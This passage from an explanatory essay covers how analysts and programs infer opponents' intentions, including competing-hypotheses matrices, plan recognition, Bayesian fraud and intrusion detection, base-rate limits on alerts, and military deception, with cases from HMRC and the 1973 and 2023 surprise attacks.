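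ACH's defenders also value it for reasons other than accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that such techniques force analysts to set out their reasoning, question their assumptions and examine other explanations. Heuer likewise valued the matrix as a record that colleagues can check. Some older evidence supports structured methods in general. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Robert Folker of the U.S. Air Force tested them at joint intelligence centres and concluded in 2000 that analysts would benefit from using them more. Defenders can also point out that test problems about tribes and graffiti artists differ greatly from real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that does not help when every hypothesis is supplied is unlikely to help on a messier problem.

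The argument from the written record is the best of these, but the experiment weakens it. Only 64% of the ACH users reached the conclusion that their own matrix supported, compared with all 16 of the other participants whose working the researchers could follow. A supervisor who checked the matrices would have read the wrong reasons for about a third of the conclusions. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) makes a related criticism, that Heuer's approach addresses psychological bias but not errors of inference. Teaching the inference directly may work better. In an earlier study by Mandel, which Karvetski and Mandel describe, only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, but an analyst who is inconsistent in this way can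 hardly be reasoning well.

### Matching actions to known plans

ACH relies on people to propose the hypotheses and judge how well the evidence fits them, whereas a program must be given the hypotheses and a way to judge the fit. *Plan recognition* is inferring an actor's goal and remaining steps from the actions seen so far. One way to automate it is to give the program a *plan library*, a list of possible plans with the steps in each.

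Suppose a hospital's defenders keep a library of three plans that an intruder might follow. An intruder who wants patient records probes the network, breaks into a machine, gains administrator's rights, finds the database and copies it. One who wants a ransom takes the same first three steps, then deletes the backups and encrypts the files. One who wants free computing power probes the network, breaks in and installs a program that mines cryptocurrency. After the break-in, all three plans fit what the defenders have seen. If the intruder then gains administrator's rights, the third plan becomes less likely. If the intruder deletes the backups, the defenders can infer that the goal is a ransom and that the next step is to encrypt the files, and they may have time to disconnect the file servers.

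Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman developed this idea for intrusion detection. In their model, an attacker works through one or more plans and at each moment picks from a set of possible next steps. The program scores an explanation of the attacker's actions by multiplying the probability that the attacker has the proposed goals, the probability of choosing the proposed ways to reach them, and the probability of each step picked along the way. It can therefore follow an intruder who pursues two goals at once and switches between them. It can also draw conclusions from what the intruder hasn't done. For example, an intruder who has had administrator rights for a week and hasn't touched the backups is probably not after a ransom. Geib and Goldman also wanted programs to infer steps that nobody saw. If a hospital's password file turns up on an outside server, somebody must have copied it,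 even if no alarm went off.

### Working backwards from cost

A plan library is useful only if somebody can list the plans, and Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, point out that in many fields nobody can. Miquel Ramírez and Héctor Geffner (2009 and 2010) replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for the most efficient way to reach a goal, like the one that controls the guard in a computer game. Observed actions count as evidence for a goal if they lie on an efficient route to it, and as evidence against it if they would waste the effort of somebody pursuing it.

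For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. The *extra cost* is the first minus the second. Ramírez and Geffner then set

odds of the observations given a goal = exp(−*b* × extra cost)

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*, and *b* expresses how strictly the analyst expects the opponent to avoid waste. Dividing these odds by one plus themselves gives the likelihood, the probability of the observations given the goal, and Bayes' rule does the rest.

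Suppose a patrol sees a raiding party enter a mountain pass. The party might be heading for a fuel depot or a bridge, which the staff considered equally likely before the sighting. The quickest route to the depot through the pass takes as long as the quickest route that avoids it. To the bridge, the quickest route through the pass takes four hours longer than the quickest route that avoids it. The staff sets *b* at 1 per hour.

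| Target | Extra cost | Odds of the observation | Likelihood | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | exp(0) = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.018) = 0.965 |
| Bridge | 4 | exp(−4) = 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 ÷ (0.50 + 0.018) = 0.035 |

The likelihood for the depot is only 0.50 because a party going there could just as well have taken the other route. This is still about 28 times the likelihood for the bridge, so the probability that the party is heading for the depot is 96.5%. If avoiding the pass would have added two hours to the party's trip to the depot, the extra cost would be −2 and the likelihood 0.88.

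The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the staff thinks the party is tired, lost or indifferent to long marches, it might set *b* at 0.25, and the depot's probability drops to 65%. If *b* stays at 1 but the bridge started out ten times as likely as the depot, the depot gets about 74%. The staff also has to estimate the costs as the raiders see them, so mirror imaging can enter here too. A pass that looks slow to an officer with lorries may be a normal walk for people who grew up in the mountains.

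Nashed and Zilberstein list other weaknesses. Planning for every goal takes a lot of computing. Methods of this kind assume that the opponent acts optimally, or nearly so, and need an accurate model of how it makes decisions. Many also need error-free observations. Researchers have studied opponents who act less than optimally, but according to the survey this had not yet produced more effective recognition programs. A raiding party that knows about the patrol can also walk through the pass to mislead it.

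### Linking payments into one scheme

In fraud detection, the actions are payments and log-ins. A single payment to a stranger looks ordinary, so the analyst often has to find out first which actions belong together. Suppose a customer reports a romance scam, and the bank confirms that the money went to a money mule's account. The analyst wants to know whether a second account, which received money from a different customer, belongs to the same gang. Among accounts like it, the odds of belonging to the gang are 1 to 200.

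Somebody opened both accounts from the same phone. This would happen perhaps 40% of the time if one gang ran both and 0.1% of the time if not, so the likelihood ratio is 400 and the odds become 2 to 1. The second account also sends money on within an hour of receiving it, as 80% of the gang's accounts do and 4% of others. That ratio is 20, and the probability that the accounts belong together rises to 98%. The customer's description of the payment as a loan to a friend adds nothing, because honest customers and victims both write that. (The low starting odds matter much more when a bank screens all its accounts than when it follows up one confirmed fraud.)

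Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if the items are independent under each hypothesis. If the account holders also share a home address, that adds little once the analyst knows they share a phone, because two sisters who live together could easily share both. People are bad at noticing such overlap. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

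Once the analyst has linked the accounts, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan's script for romance scams can serve as a plan library. If the second customer has so far sent two small sums, the bank can expect further requests and warn the customer in time. A program that required a fixed order, though, would lose track of scammers who return to an earlier scene.

### Reading a player from the play

Much of the research on this kind of inference uses games, where a program can watch thousands of rounds and find out who won. Nashed and Zilberstein divide the state of a game into variables the player can see and variables it cannot. The hidden variables can include the opponent's plans as well as its cards or the position of its army. In robot football, their main example, a player may predict where one robot will be a moment later or whether the other team will play more aggressively in the second half.

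A poker player can estimate a stranger's type from how they bet. Suppose strangers come in two equally common types: cautious players, who raise on 20% of hands, and aggressive players, who raise on 60%. A stranger raises on the first three hands and folds the fourth. The probability of a cautious player doing this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064, and for an aggressive player it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0864. The ratio is 13.5, so there is a 93% probability that the stranger is aggressive. This changes how the player should interpret the next raise. If both types always raise on the best fifth of hands, a cautious player who raises always has one of those hands, while an aggressive player who raises has one only a third of the time.

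*Opponent Modeling in Interesting Adversarial Environments* (Borghetti, 2008) describes a poker program, PokeMinn, that learned by watching its opponents. It could improve its results even against programs that were trying to play an equilibrium strategy, because they could only approximate one. Borghetti also devised a way to measure how well a program predicts its opponent separately from how much it wins, since winnings also depend on the cards and on how well the program uses its predictions. The same measure can detect that an opponent has strayed from equilibrium play and so may be exploitable.

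Nashed and Zilberstein cite research on rock, paper, scissors in which people played in exploitable patterns that their human opponents failed to recognise. A player who does spot a pattern may still wait to exploit it, because doing so reveals that they have noticed it.

### Language models

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read evidence in ordinary prose and suggest explanations that nobody has put in a library in the required form. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) uses a language model to interpret cyberattacks. The model proposes several explanations for a whole campaign, each combining factors such as the attacker's possible strategies. A program scores how closely each factor's description matches the observations and adjusts the score for factors that strengthen or weaken each other. Domain experts refine those adjustments. The people responsible set a threshold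 beforehand, higher where a mistake would be more serious. If no explanation reaches it, the system presents the remaining ones and the evidence that would decide between them.

Pareschi thinks that concluding too early is especially dangerous with an intelligent opponent, who can work out how the analysts reason and give them the clues they expect. An attacker might also combine familiar tools in an unfamiliar way, and a system that only compares the tools with past attacks would miss the new combination. The two demonstrations, one on an epidemic and one on a cyberattack, are worked examples, so they show how the method runs but not how often it is right. Similarity between texts is also a doubtful substitute for a likelihood, because descriptions of a ransom attack and of data theft share most of their words, and only the few steps that differ have diagnostic value.

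Other researchers have studied language models that infer what cooperative people mean. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) collects papers from a workshop on *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. One speaker, Marten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, described critical gaps in how language models make inferences about individuals, relationships and cultures. Another, the Oxford psychologist Geoff Bird, wanted researchers to abandon tests and benchmarks he considered inadequate. If he is right, high scores on those tests are also hard to interpret.

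One of the papers describes SAMI, a program that over ten semesters suggested contacts to more than 11,000 online students at the Georgia Institute of Technology based on their posts. Its language model sometimes misread the posts. In the paper's example, a user writes that they are a researcher in Atlanta and were born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as their current home. SAMI's designers therefore added a second layer that traces and corrects such errors after a user complains. A hospital's software can't rely on complaints to correct its errors about an intruder's intentions, because the intruder has no reason to report them.

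### Where the inference breaks down

The hospital's three intruders all began by probing the network and breaking in, and no method can tell plans apart by the steps they share. But the defender needs to tell plans apart only where it would respond differently, and disconnecting the first infected machine stops all three intruders. The lorries at the northern crossing are a harder problem if the staff has one reserve and the two crossings are far apart, because it has to choose where to send the reserve before the plans diverge. It may do best to keep the reserve within reach of either crossing, even though it will arrive late at either.

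A more serious failure occurs when the true plan is missing from the list. Heuer warned that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Programs have the same weakness, because they apply Bayes' rule in a way that divides 100% of the probability among the hypotheses they have. Suppose the raiding party takes a route with an extra cost of 10 for the depot and 14 for the bridge. The likelihoods are tiny, about 0.00005 for the depot and 0.000001 for the bridge, but the first is about 55 times the second, so the program reports a 98% chance that the party is going to the depot, even though the route makes no sense for either target.

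One remedy is to add a hypothesis for "something else". If the staff gives this hypothesis a starting probability of 1% and assumes that such a party would take the observed route 1% of the time, its probability rises to about 81%. Both 1% figures are guesses, but even poor guesses draw attention to the problem. Pareschi's system has the same weakness, because its library must already contain the true factors or others that combine to make them. CIA analysts were in a similar position in October 1973, when they asked whether Egypt could win a war and gave little weight to the possibility that its president would fight for less.

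A defender sometimes has to respond before it has enough evidence. Pareschi's advice to wait for strong evidence when a mistake would be harmful assumes that waiting does little harm, which is often untrue during an attack. The defender can sometimes get evidence sooner by acting in a way that makes the opponent reveal its intentions, and Nashed and Zilberstein mention research on programs that consider whether to take such an action. For example, a bank that has seconds to judge a card payment can ask the customer to confirm it on a separate device. The real cardholder nearly always can, and a thief who has only the card number usually cannot, so the answer has a high likelihood ratio. The same question is nearly useless against a romance scam, because the victim wants the payment to go through and will confirm it just as any other customer would.

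## Finding rare opponents among many innocent people

A confirmed fraud gives a bank a lead, but usually the bank has no lead and must look for thieves among all its customers, nearly all of whom are honest. Network defenders search for a few intruders among millions of ordinary log-ins, and counter-terrorism agencies search for a few plotters in a whole population. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are hostile. When it is very low, most alerts are false, even from a good detector.

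### What a low base rate does to a detector

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. It therefore raises 900 correct alerts and 9,990 *false alarms*, so only 8.3% of the 10,890 alerts are fraud. The table shows how these figures change if the detector improves.

| Detector | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Share of alerts that are fraud |
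|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.09% | 900 | 899 | 50% |

Catching every fraud would barely raise the share of alerts that are fraud, because nearly all the alerts come from honest payments. For half the alerts to be fraud, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

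A much larger share of the original detector's alerts would also be correct if fraud were more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that at a base rate of 1%, 47.6% of alerts from a defence with the same error rates would be correct. If a bank drives away most of its thieves, the share of correct alerts will fall, even though its detector is as good as before.

Under Bayes' rule, an alert from this detector is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 90, but the starting odds of guilt are 1 to 999. People who hear that a system wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people often conclude that a flagged person is 99% likely to be guilty. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) identifies this mistake in mass surveillance as the *prosecutor's fallacy*.

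Suppose 600 people in a country of 60 million are planning a terrorist attack, and a screening program catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. The program will flag 540 plotters and about 60,000 innocent people. Reinhardt distinguishes the probability that *some* person will act from the probability that *this* person will. An agency could be almost certain that somebody is planning an attack, while each person it has flagged has a less than 1% chance of being a plotter.

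### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) was the first full statement of this problem in security. Axelsson imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten entries each, so 20 of the million are hostile. A detector that catches all 20 must wrongly flag no more than one innocent entry in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of the hostile entries, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. If it instead catches all of them but wrongly flags one innocent entry in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be.

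Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person would put up with. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. An opponent can exploit this. Axelsson cites old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and will react more slowly.

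Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more log entries without attracting more intruders. Whether it does depends on whether the defender counts log entries or machines. If the network has 40 machines and the two intrusions affect one machine each, the base rate is 20 in a million per log entry but 5% per machine per day. But each machine produces about 25,000 entries a day, and some will look odd even if nothing is wrong, so the defender needs a way to judge a machine's entries together.

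### Ranking, combining and checking in stages

A detector can give each case a score instead of a yes or no. Investigators then start with the highest score and work down the list until they run out of time. Where they should stop also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Combining signals can improve the scores. If the bank adds a second signal with a likelihood ratio of 20 to the one with a ratio of 90, a payment that triggers both has a 64% chance of being fraud. As with the linked accounts, this holds only if the signals are independent.

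Network defenders use a version of this called *risk-based alerting*. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data might each be harmless, but together on one machine in one day they suggest an intrusion. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five scoring rules on eight sets of alerts. They measured how often a randomly chosen real alert scored higher than a randomly chosen false one, which would be 50% of the time by chance. The severity labels that come with the alerts averaged 72%. Counting how many different kinds of alert a machine had produced within an hour achieved 87%, and a weighted combination of all five rules achieved 92%. Giving rarer kinds of alert a higher score did slightly worse than chance on average, probably because the attack caused most of the alerts in some sets.

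This measure does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing methods but can hide the problem Axelsson described. Uetz and colleagues left out one set of 130,000 alerts because the attack had caused only two of them, too few for stable results. With a score of 92%, the average real alert in a set like that would still have about 10,000 false ones above it. On a set with 44 real alerts among some 9,200, the combination scored 99%. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), major studies of tools that courts use to assess defendants before trial usually report this kind of measure and rarely report the share of "high-risk" flags that turn out to be correct.

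Defenders can also check in stages, with a simple check for everyone and a more laborious one for the few who remain. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, looked for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC pays the benefit to 6.9 million families. In a 2024 pilot it drew a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office picked out those who, according to airline data, had been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC investigated 4,183 of these matches. Experienced staff checked payroll records and dropped 527 people who evidently still worked in Britain. HMRC then stopped payments to the other 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence.

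HMRC judged 2,245 of them ineligible. They made up about 1% of the original sample, 54% of the people the travel data picked out and 61% of those left after the payroll check. The last two figures may be somewhat high, because HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply. Possibly only a few of the 2,245 were opponents in any strong sense, since most overpayments happen because families fail to report a change in their circumstances.

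### Alerts and the people who check them

A *security operations centre* is the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. Reports funded by security companies describe more alerts than these teams can investigate. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) summarises a survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them, who investigated 37%. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts.

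Other figures are far lower. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that no standard benchmark exists, and puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000. At ten minutes each, two people could handle 100. Part of the gap may come from differences in what researchers count. The centre described in *SherAgent* (2026) received thousands of raw alerts a day, but software removed duplicates and minor alerts, leaving only hundreds for people to review. Analysts there took 10 to 20 minutes over each serious alert, so 300 a day would occupy about nine people.

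Figures for banks vary just as much. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) repeats, without measuring it, the common statistic that 95% of automatic money-laundering alerts are false. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system that looked for money mules at a working institution for a month, with three analysts checking its alerts. Over 89% of the alerts were useful, compared with 61% for the older rules. The older rules' 39% share of false alerts need not conflict with the 95% figure, because mule accounts are only one part of money laundering and each institution sets its own rules.

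An institution can always reduce false alarms by accepting that it will miss more crime. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), a machine-learning program cut investigators' workload about a thousandfold compared with conventional rules, but at that setting it found only about 3.8% of the laundering. That could still be the better choice if the rules raise ten times as many alerts as investigators have time to read. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests language models on security alerts, reports both the share of alerts that reach an analyst and the share of attacks the system dismisses, because a system that dismissed every alert would look perfect on workload alone.

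### People wrongly flagged

In August 2025 HMRC extended its Child Benefit checks beyond the pilot. The experienced staff it had planned to use were unavailable, and it considered the payroll check too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved that check to the end of the process. By October it had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had accepted that 59% of them were entitled to the money and found that 38% were not. The remaining cases were undecided.

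The airline data recorded people's plans to travel, whether or not they went. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Families who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border also seemed to have emigrated. Travellers to most European countries got a 73-question form, and some had to send in bank statements and medical records while they went without the payments.

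HMRC had expected to include some eligible families, which it estimated would make up less than 1% of recipients. It considered a small administrative burden on them better than regularly asking every family to prove its eligibility. That reasoning is partly fair, since the roughly 14,000 wrongly flagged claimants were about 0.2% of the total, but a sudden loss of income is more than an administrative burden. After MPs described the approach as "cavalier", HMRC's head, John-Paul Marks, apologised, as the BBC reported in *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million, and it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April 2026. When HMRC resumed the exercise in March, it restored the payroll check, gave people at least a month to reply before stopping any payment, and opened only 50 new cases a week, later 100.

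Banks can do the same harm to one person on a larger scale. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) describes Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego who is suing Bank of America after 18 months without access to about $50,000. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports in *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* that India's central bank has proposed a narrower freeze. When banks suspect cyber fraud, they would freeze only the disputed sum and give the customer 20 days to respond.

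A detector can work despite a low base rate if its false-alarm rate is low enough. One example is *live facial recognition*, which police in London use to compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The Metropolitan Police reports in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that its cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year and raised 12 false alerts. According to the South West Londoner, only 0.56% of the force's alerts in 2025 were false, down from 87.5% in 2020. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* that British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and that the only alert was false. The two forces had about the same rate of false alarms per face, but the station cameras found nobody on the list, either because nobody on it walked past or because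 the system missed them.

The cameras flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker, as his brother, who was on the watch list. Officers held Thompson for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. He challenged the police policy in the High Court, which upheld it in April 2026, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The Metropolitan Police tells critics that trained officers review every alert before acting and that none of the 12 false alerts led to an arrest, but a count of arrests leaves out stops like Thompson's. According to the force's annual report, eight of ten false alerts involved Black people. The police consider the sample too small to be statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

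### When the opponent is known to be there

A battalion staff facing an enemy across a river knows the enemy exists and has to work out which of a few plans it will follow, each fairly likely to begin with. A game player is in the same position, because the opponent is whoever is playing the other side. In the earlier example, lorries and bridging equipment with a combined likelihood ratio of 48 raised the chance of a northern crossing from 30% to 95%. Equally strong evidence about one of the bank's million payments would raise the chance of fraud only from 0.1% to 4.6%.

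Once a bank knows that a payment is fraudulent, most of its difficulty is over, because it can refuse the payment. A military staff that has identified the enemy has only begun its work, because the enemy will react to whatever it does. The common risk calculation, which Reinhardt criticises for assuming an attack, therefore suits a battalion in contact with the enemy much better than it suits officials searching cargo for smuggled nuclear material.

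Soldiers fighting guerrillas face both problems. They know the enemy is in the town, but a person at a window with a mobile phone could be a lookout or just calling home, and thousands of other residents have phones too. Game companies also search for rare opponents when they look for cheats among their players.

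## Detecting deception

The raiders in the mountain pass and the lorries at the northern crossing may have been there only for the defenders to see. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, define deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. For a deception to succeed, the target has to believe something false and act on that belief in a way that helps the deceiver. An army that expects a northern attack but keeps its reserve between the two crossings has lost very little, although people often count a deception as a success as soon as the target believes it.

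### Hiding the real and showing the false

The US National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) divides deception into hiding information and putting out false information. Barton Whaley, a pioneer in the study of military deception, made a similar division in *Towards a General Theory of Deception* (1982) and named six tricks. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project, has used these six tricks to analyse propaganda.

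| Trick | What the deceiver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides the real by making it invisible | An intruder deletes the log entries that recorded the break-in |
| Repackaging | Hides the real by disguising it | In 1941 Germany passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise for invading Britain |
| Dazzling | Hides the real among confusing signals | A gang sends stolen money through dozens of accounts |
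| Mimicking | Shows the false by copying something real | An intruder uses another group's tools and keeps its working hours |
| Inventing | Shows the false by creating something new | A fraudster applies for credit as a person who does not exist |
| Decoying | Shows the false by drawing attention elsewhere | In 1944 the Allies simulated an army preparing to land at Calais |

Most deceptions hide something real and show something false. To create a *synthetic identity*, a fraudster combines a real identity number, perhaps a child's, with an invented name and date of birth. The fraudster borrows and repays small sums until lenders trust the new customer, then borrows as much as possible and disappears. The holder of a stolen card usually notices and complains, but a synthetic identity has no real customer to do so, and the bank may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt.

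Intruders can plant evidence that blames another group. In an example from Pareschi, an intruder gets in through a compromised software update, stays dormant for about 90 days, uses only ordinary administrators' tools and copies data out while the victim's backups are running. The intruder could be a state intelligence agency, a gang of skilled criminals, or a state agency pretending to be criminals. A tool known to be a criminal gang's would fit either of the last two explanations. Pareschi's similarity scores did not settle which of the three explanations was correct.

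A deceiver can try to make the target certain of something false or merely unsure what is true. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies threatened to invade Scandinavia, southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans. The simulated army opposite Calais was meant to convince the Germans of one false landing site, and strong German forces waited near Calais for six weeks after the landings. But Daniel and colleagues point out that the Germans still covered the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg, so even this famous deception did not fully convince them. Commanders seldom rely entirely on one forecast, and a plan meant to mislead them often only confuses them.

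### What a staged signal is worth

Suppose a military staff thinks an attack is equally likely at the northern and southern crossings. The probability of hearing heavy radio traffic in the north is 0.8 before a northern attack and 0.1 before a southern one. If the staff hears the traffic, the chance of a northern attack is, by Bayes' rule, 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

Now suppose that an enemy planning to attack in the south stages northern radio traffic half the time, and that the staff hears staged traffic as often as real traffic. The probability of hearing northern traffic before a southern attack becomes half of 0.8 plus half of 0.1, which is 0.45. If the staff hears the traffic, the chance of a northern attack is then 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.45), or 64%. If a southern attacker always stages the traffic, the chance stays at 50% after the staff hears it. If, in addition, a northern attacker keeps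 radio silence half the time, northern traffic becomes evidence of a southern attack, and the chance of a northern one falls to 36%.

Collecting more signals may help little. Suppose the staff also sees tents and lorries in the north, and each is as informative as the radio traffic. With no deception, the three signals together would make a northern attack 99.8% likely. But an enemy who stages one of them will probably stage all three. If an enemy attacking in the south does this half the time, the chance of a northern attack is only 67%, and ten more such signals would not raise it. The staff needs evidence that is hard to fake. For example, if the enemy has only enough bridging equipment for one crossing, it cannot show the equipment in the north and use it in the south.

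### Looking for the false signal

Kott and Ownby list three ways in which software might discover deception, which they wanted for DARPA's RAID programme.

One way to detect deception is to ask which hypothesis would benefit the enemy most if the defenders accepted it. Suppose the southern crossing is easy and the northern one is difficult even when unguarded. The enemy would then gain more by convincing the defenders of a northern attack than of a southern one, so the defenders should check the northern evidence more carefully. That does not make a northern attack unlikely, because an enemy who really meant to attack there would want the defenders to dismiss the evidence.

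*Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues) applies similar reasoning to the party game Mafia, in which players have secret roles. Saying "I am the detective" does not make a player the detective, so a program should work out which roles would have a reason to say it. A Mafia player might say it to avoid suspicion, and an innocent player might say it to give the real detective time to gather information.

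Another method is to examine the preconditions of each course of action. The enemy can cross in the north only if it has a usable road, fuel and bridging equipment there. To make the staff expect a northern crossing, it has to make these seem present, and to conceal one, it has to make them seem absent, so its deception is most likely to involve them. A bank can check a suspicious customer in a similar way. A real 40-year-old has usually left two decades of old addresses, employers and phone contracts, while a synthetic identity of the same age may have a credit history that began 18 months ago.

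Kott and Ownby would also compare current evidence with earlier expectations and look for unexplained deviations. If the enemy were about to attack in the north, the staff would expect field hospitals and ammunition dumps as well as radio traffic. Heuer, in an essay in Daniel and colleagues' collection, warns that people easily overlook missing evidence. In one experiment, people who saw a list of reasons why a car might not start barely noticed when major ones were missing. Analysts who use Heuer's matrix can guard against this because they also list evidence they would expect to see but haven't.

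An opponent can turn these methods against the defender. Kott and Ownby worried that an enemy could deceive a program by producing the patterns it looks for. An enemy who holds an exercise every autumn can also teach the defender to expect one.

### Why confirming a belief works best

Heuer concluded that it is far easier to reinforce a target's beliefs than to change them. In one experiment he cites, psychologists briefly showed people playing cards, some of which were red spades or black hearts. People were slower and less accurate at identifying these trick cards, even after they knew the pack contained some. In another, researchers slowly brought blurred photographs of everyday things into focus. People who started with a blurrier picture needed a sharper one to recognise the object, presumably because they were holding on to an early wrong guess. Intelligence analysts usually start with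 the least clear evidence, because they follow a problem from the beginning.

People can also keep a false belief after its source has been discredited. Researchers asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them feedback unrelated to how well they had done. Even after the researchers explained this, people still believed they were good or bad at the task, as the feedback had suggested. Heuer inferred that an agency may keep the impressions it got from a spy after discovering that the spy was working for the other side.

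A deceiver who tells the target what it already expects can get away with mistakes, because the target will explain away most contradictory evidence. In 1941, Stalin expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before invading, and German deception encouraged that expectation. According to Whaley, the deception made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

Whaley collected 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Heuer calculated from them that deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was tried, although the target had received some warning in every case. The true success rate is probably lower, since failed deceptions are less likely to end up in a collection of surprises. Heuer also found that 79% of the deceptions exploited something the target already believed, but this does not show that other deceptions fail. If both percentages refer to the same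 cases, at least 57% of the deceptions that did not exploit existing beliefs succeeded.

### The surprises of 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria's attack in October 1973 surprised Israel as well as the CIA, because Israeli leaders also thought that the Arab states would wait until they had enough air power. Abraham Ben-Zvi, whose study Heuer describes, compared this with four other surprise attacks: Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, China's entry into the Korean War and its attack on India in 1962. In all five cases the defenders had specific reports of preparations but discounted them because they conflicted with a long-held assumption about what the enemy wanted. When the American intelligence agencies reviewed their own work from before the 1973 war, they found that analysts had often hastily compared each day's reports with those of the day before. No single day's reports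 were enough to change their minds, and nobody systematically examined all the reports together.

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and one day after the 1973 war began, Hamas attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* describes the Israeli military's first official account of its mistakes. An English summary, quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), blames the mistaken assumption that Hamas neither wanted a large war nor was preparing for one. Israeli intelligence officials thought that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza. Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* describes how Hamas encouraged this belief by publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared to break through the Israeli division around Gaza.

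Hamas was much less successful at hiding its plan. Its leaders began discussing a large attack after the 2014 war, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after taking over in Gaza in 2017. Israeli intelligence obtained the plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", in 2018 and dismissed it as unrealistic. The chief of staff knew nothing about the plan, according to Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, quotes an email that a sergeant in Israeli military intelligence sent to senior officers shortly before the attack, saying that Hamas had practised the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper".

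Between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, 45 SIM cards became active in Gaza. Michigan Public (2025) reports that agents of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, dismissed this warning sign because a similar number had become active a year earlier. At 4:30 a.m. on the day of the attack, the agency's chief briefed deputies about the worrying signs, and a team went south, but it was far too small.

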